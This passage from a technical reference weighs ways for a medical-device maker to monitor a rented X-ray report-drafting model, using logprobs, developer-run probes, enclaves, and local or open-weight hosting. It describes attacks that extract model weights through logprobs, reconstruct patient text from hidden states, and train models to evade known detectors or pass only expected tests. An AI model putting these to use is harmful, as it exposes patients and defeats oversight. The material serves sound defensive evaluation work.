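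Partial explanations are improving. Anthropic's team uses internal evidence to investigate why its models misbehaved in particular incidents. One of its tools, the Jacobian lens, translates hidden states into words by estimating how small changes in a middle layer affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that more reliably reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. In the missed pneumothorax case, such a tool might show "pneumothorax" in the middle layers even though the model wrote "no pneumothorax". That would be a reason to investigate the last layers, but a replay or a steering experiment would still have to confirm that the error arose there.

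Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A device manufacturer should be at least as cautious, since it would apply them to medical images and to a model it probably didn't build.

An incomplete explanation can still be enough to protect patients. If tests show that the tool misses pneumothoraces mainly when the patient has no chest drain, a manufacturer that controls the model can retrain it on more untreated cases. A manufacturer that rents the model can add a separate pneumothorax detector or warn radiologists not to rely on that part of the draft. The manufacturer doesn't need to know which layer lost the signal in either case, but it does need new X-rays to show that the misses have stopped.

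## How could access be provided, and what would it cost?

A manufacturer that rents its model from a developer can use token probabilities or hidden states only if the developer provides access to them. The options range from an extra field in an API response to a full copy of the model. Computing is a small part of the cost of most options. Labeled drafts, clinicians' time and agreements between companies cost more. Most of the published pilots come from outside medicine.

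| Arrangement | What the monitor gains | Whom it must trust | Who pays | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API that returns token probabilities | Probabilities for every draft | The developer, to keep offering them | Manufacturer, for storage and analysis | The numbers may shift or disappear |
| Probe run by the developer | A risk score for every draft | The developer, to run the probe properly | Developer for computing; labeled drafts are open to negotiation | The developer has to retest and perhaps retrain the probe |
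| Secure environment | Results of approved analyses on one version | The chip maker, the cloud company and the approved software | Whoever rents the server | The evaluator has to repeat the analysis |
| Installed copy of a closed model | Control over updates; internals only if the license allows it | The developer, about what is in the sealed copy | Hospital or manufacturer | Nothing changes until the host installs the new version |
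| Open-weight model | Full white-box access | The developer, about the training data | Hospital or manufacturer | The old version remains available |

### An API that returns token probabilities

The manufacturer adds a setting to each request, and the API returns the log-probability of every token in the draft and of some alternatives to each. The manufacturer's software stores these numbers with the draft and could then, for example, flag any draft in which the word "no" had a probability below 0.7. With 300 tokens per draft and 20 alternatives per token, the running example's 10,000 drafts would add about half a gigabyte of data a month.

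The main risk is that the developer withdraws the option to return log-probabilities. Google introduced it for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". The forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 had begun returning an error overnight. In August 2026, another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's developer forum, which gave no reason, was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

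OpenAI has also reduced the number of alternatives it returns per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five instead of 20, and only in some configurations, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Chauvin and colleagues tested services through OpenRouter and found that Azure and Fireworks AI returned five alternatives, xAI returned eight and the others returned 20. Fewer alternatives mean a rougher estimate of entropy.

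A manufacturer that loses access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence instead. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on models that grade summaries. Scores based on token probabilities held up better on subjective questions with older GPT models, but stated confidence did better with GPT-5-era models. This is encouraging for language-model judges, but the study did not test whether a drafting tool's stated confidence is lower when it has misread an X-ray.

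### A probe that the developer runs

Here the hidden states stay on the developer's servers. The manufacturer supplies drafts that clinicians have labeled as right or wrong, and the developer trains a probe on the corresponding hidden states. Each API response then includes the draft and the probe's estimate of the risk that the draft contains an error, such as 0.31.

Google already uses probes like this in public versions of Gemini, though to detect misuse rather than medical errors. They followed from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to check each request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved when a language model checked the 8% of requests for which the probe's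 result was least certain, although the margins of error were wide.

Probes save computing by reusing numbers that the model already produces. Anthropic found that simple probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no additional computing. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), copying one layer's hidden states added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067% to the processing time for batches of eight.

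However, probes can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. One probe from Kramár and colleagues, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Training on long prompts cut the miss rate on long prompts to about 1%, at 22 times the training cost. Redesigned probes trained only on short prompts did almost as well. A probe for X-ray drafts might fail similarly on patients with unusually long histories, so its test set should include such patients.

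The manufacturer also has to trust the developer's choices. When setting the alarm threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. That weighting makes sense for a service with millions of innocent users, but a hospital may prefer several false alarms to one missed pneumothorax. The developer should therefore return the score itself so the manufacturer can choose its own threshold.

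The manufacturer can check the scores without seeing any hidden states. It sends X-rays with known diagnoses, has clinicians mark the errors in the drafts, and counts how many of those errors received a high score. If the probe catches 80% of errors, the manufacturer needs about 61 errors to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. At a 2% error rate, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 drafts to find that many, which would take around 150 hours at three minutes per draft.

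An update to the model can make the probe useless, but the developer has the new version first and can retrain the probe before release. Smaller changes in how the developer serves the model may do no harm. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that those reading the model's representation of the prompt still worked after changes in batch size and numerical precision. The same changes can alter the wording of the draft, which is an additional problem for probes that read the draft's hidden states, as ReXTrust does.

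### A secure environment for approved analyses

A secure enclave, the kind of protected processor area that hardware attestation relies on, encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the server can't read it. A developer and an independent evaluator can both send secrets into an enclave and receive only the results they agreed on. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works. In the X-ray example, the steps would be:

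1. The developer or the evaluator rents a server with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software, and both parties check that it is running what they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads X-rays with known diagnoses and the code for the test. Either can first provide a mock version so that the other can write compatible code.
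4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party can hide some of its code if software confirms that the hidden part uses only functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result, such as the number of missed pneumothoraces.

Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private set of safety prompts. The test ran on a server with one Nvidia H100 processor, and encryption increased the computing required by less than 5%. The evaluator, the nonprofit AVERI, received the model's outputs and graded them. It did not analyze hidden states, although the approved code could in principle include a probe.

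The pilot required more trust in Google than the design is meant to require. Google's software for running the model included proprietary parts that the evaluator couldn't fully inspect. Google also owned the cloud service and operated the system that verified the enclave's signature. AVERI knew about the proprietary software and accepted the setup. Larger models would need many linked processors, which the team has not yet tried.

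Getting people to agree took more effort than the computing. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that an earlier trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran in under two hours once everything was in place. That trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had anything secret to protect.

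Medicine has a precedent in MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on data that never leaves the hospital. Trask and colleagues note that it has also been used to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models inside an enclave.

A result from an enclave applies only to the version of the model tested there. If the developer updates the model, the evaluator has to repeat the test. Even without an update, the developer would need something like hardware attestation to prove that the tested version is the one drafting reports for patients. Enclaves therefore suit tests before a release and investigations after an incident better than checks of every draft.

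Some analyses don't need an enclave. In a 2023 pilot that Beers and Toner describe, researchers studied which videos the French platform Dailymotion recommended. They wrote their code on mock data, Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real data, and the researchers received only the results. A manufacturer could use the same method to count how often a hospital's radiologists correct "no pneumothorax", without receiving any patient records.

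### A closed model on local servers

A developer can also license a sealed copy of its model to run in the customer's own data center. Google began offering Gemini this way in 2025. For the X-ray tool, this would keep images and prompts within the hospital group and prevent unannounced updates, because the group would decide when to install a new version. It might not provide token probabilities or hidden states, since the copy returns only what its license and software allow.

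The developer's main worry is that someone will copy the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model so that it could keep its test questions secret. Encrypted hardware makes copying harder, but the developer still has to trust the customer who physically controls the machine.

The customer also gives up the savings from sharing servers. Ten thousand drafts a month is about 14 an hour. If each took ten seconds to generate, a dedicated server would be busy about 4% of the time, and the group would pay for the idle time too. A manufacturer that served 20 such groups from one set of machines could keep the hardware much busier, but the images would then leave the hospitals.

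### Open-weight models

An open-weight model gives the manufacturer every kind of technical access covered in this reference without anyone's permission. The manufacturer can record token probabilities, train probes, rerun a two-year-old draft on the exact weights that produced it, and publish what it finds. It can also use tools that other people have built for open models. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to translate hidden states into readable text, with versions released for several popular open models.

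The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. This gap may matter less for X-ray reports than for general tasks, because medical training can be more important than model size. In Kale and Bajwa's tests, for example, Lingshu found far more pneumothoraces than a general model about ten times its size. A manufacturer should compare candidate models on its own X-rays before assuming that a closed model is safer.

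Hosting costs depend heavily on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would need 25 H100s just to hold the weights. Compression reduces the memory needed but can change the model's drafts. Recording hidden states from a model that large also takes substantial engineering, which Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes.

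The host becomes responsible for installing security patches, controlling who can reach the server and keeping the service running around the clock. Anyone can also download the same weights and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues explain that white-box access makes such searches much more effective. Open weights also don't reveal what data the model was trained on.

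A manufacturer can also keep a closed model for drafting and run an open one beside it as a monitor. The Japanese company Rakuten uses such a "sidecar" to find personal information in text, according to Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on it. Goodfire reports that probes on the sidecar's hidden states scored 96%, compared with 51% when the same model judged the text directly. It also reports that the probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common language-model judges. Goodfire sells this kind of work. The task is also easier than checking an X-ray draft, because the personal information is in the text.

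### Trade secrets and stolen models

Developers have a real reason to be careful with token probabilities. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers, by a table of weights *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The software then converts the scores *z* into probabilities. The scores can vary in at most *d* independent directions, and *d* may be only a few thousand when the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects more than *d* sets of scores can count those directions to find *d*, and then reconstruct *W* up to an unknown linear transformation.

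In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The APIs returned only the most likely tokens, so the team also used logit bias, a setting that can raise a chosen token's score enough for it to appear in the list. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

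The attack recovered one layer, a small part of the model that can't write a report by itself. Carlini and colleagues also developed a version for APIs that return no probabilities but still allow logit bias, so withholding probabilities is not a complete defense. A developer could instead give medical customers probabilities without logit bias. Customers can also benefit from what leaks. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same mathematical property to estimate the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden states and showed that it can reveal certain kinds of model updates.

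Raw hidden states are riskier to release than a single risk score because they reveal far more. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and internal activity could allow an outsider to reconstruct parts of the model. They suggest letting developers object to a specific request and having someone else settle the dispute. The best argument for having the developer run the probe is that the monitor would then need only the score, not the hidden states.

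Casper and colleagues compare evaluators who need more than a score to financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. They add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than evaluators to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

### Patient data in the numbers

Token probabilities and hidden states can reveal the text that produced them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies how an attacker who sees only a model's token probabilities can reconstruct a hidden prompt. In the X-ray tool, the prompt contains the reason for the exam and perhaps a previous report.

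Hidden states and similar vectors may reveal more. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings, and recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. The translation tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built can reveal traits that the text only implies, such as a user's gender or occupation. Removing the patient's name before storing hidden states is therefore not enough to make them anonymous.

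This objection is strong against sending hidden states to another company or keeping them for years. It is weaker against running a probe on the developer's servers, since the developer has already received the X-ray and the prompt, and can compute the score and delete the hidden states within a second. Anyone who stores them should protect them as carefully as the images. The storage needed is manageable, because one layer of a model with 4,096 numbers per token would produce about 25 gigabytes for the text of 10,000 drafts.

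### Tuning a model to a known detector

A developer that knows how a monitor works can train its model to be flagged less often without making fewer mistakes. Even a well-intentioned developer can do this by releasing the version with the fewest flags, which favors errors that the probe misses. The same problem arises with a language-model judge.

Known test sets have the same problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to behave safely only on expected tests. Test questions can also leak into training by accident, and Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of leakage in roughly half of 31 models.

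Keeping the test X-rays secret helps, but many access arrangements don't allow it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most proposals protect the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's, for instance by letting the developer read all of the evaluator's code. With an ordinary API, the developer sees every test image, but an enclave can protect both sides' secrets.

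No secrecy is possible for a probe that the developer runs itself. The manufacturer needs an independent check, and random clinician review provides one.

### False alarms and clinicians' time

A probe that costs almost nothing to run can still take up a lot of clinicians' time if it raises many false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested whether probes on AI agents kept to a chosen false-alarm rate. On one task, a threshold set using 100 harmless cases should have kept the rate to at most 10%, but the rate in the test was 18.7%. On two other tasks, the rate stayed below 10%.

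If the monitor flagged 10% of the X-ray tool's 9,800 sound drafts each month, it would raise 980 false alarms, which would take 49 hours to read. At 18.7%, it would raise about 1,830, which would take 92 hours. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* did not measure the cost of human review, so we can't tell from its figures whether the alarms were worth it. False alarms could also do less visible harm if radiologists start to dismiss alarms without looking.

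To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%, the manufacturer also needs about 300 sound drafts that raise no alarm. It has to repeat this test after each update, on recent drafts from every kind of hospital it serves. A language model can reduce clinicians' load by checking the drafts that the probe flags. Clinicians then see only the drafts that both flag, but they will miss some errors that only the probe caught.

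### The burden on small manufacturers

Most of these costs are about the same for a company with three customers as for one with 300. These fixed costs include the 150 hours of reading needed to check a probe, the lawyers for an enclave agreement and the engineers for a local server. A rule that required every manufacturer to monitor hidden states could therefore push small companies out of the market or toward the few developers that offer a ready-made probe.

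Sharing probes and labeled data would lower the cost. A developer could train one probe for all its radiology customers, and hospitals could contribute to a common set of labeled X-rays. Each manufacturer would still need to run a smaller test on its own product, because the product's prompts and retrieved reports affect which errors occur.

A small manufacturer should also find out whether it needs a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its output detected errors about as well as probes or better in every model with more than 410 million parameters. According to the study, probes are still useful when a system has to raise an alarm before it writes anything. A drafting tool can usually wait a few seconds, so its manufacturer should test output confidence first because it is cheaper, even though a trained probe did better in the endoscopy comparison.

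### Could confidential access replace public access?

Confidential access is enough to answer some questions. An evaluator working under the developer's security controls can find out whether a new version misses more pneumothoraces, whether a probe uses the image, or whether the training data included children. The public can benefit from the answers without having the weights. But the evaluator can't tell a radiologist which of this morning's drafts is wrong, so confidential access can supplement daily monitoring but not replace it.

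Evaluators don't often get this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of outside evaluations. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices and compare this arrangement to the work of more than 300 international nuclear inspectors. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also favors on-site evaluation but calls it currently unfeasible, and instead proposes technical and legal safeguards for remote access.

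Developers may be becoming more open to giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. The plan concerns the risks of frontier AI development, but a medical evaluator could use a similar arrangement.

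A regulator can already act as the confidential reader of documents. The law firm MoFo compares the FDA's proposed master file to an arrangement in which a gel-capsule maker shares its recipe with the agency but not with the drug company. The EU's AI Office can go further and examine the model itself, for the office's own purposes.

If access is voluntary, the developer can refuse the question that matters most. In the OpenMined pilots, the owner of the model or data could approve or reject every analysis. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation that makes owners comply with important research. A manufacturer could partly solve this problem with a contract clause that lets a named evaluator test each new version and investigate serious incidents.

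Hospitals would have to rely on the evaluator's report, so it has to contain enough for them to judge the result. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For the X-ray tool, a useful public report would include:

- the device, the model version and its hash, and the date of the test
- the kinds of access the evaluator had, and any analysis the developer refused or limited
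- how many X-rays it used, from what kinds of patients and scanners, and who established the correct diagnoses
- misses and false alarms for each dangerous finding, with margins of error
- who paid for the work, and whether the developer could change the report before publication
- which changes to the model or device would make the result out of date

The evaluator can report all of these items without publishing weights, hidden states, patient data or the test X-rays. The developer may object to disclosing which analyses it refused to allow, but without that information a hospital can't distinguish a model that passed every test from one whose developer allowed only the easy tests.
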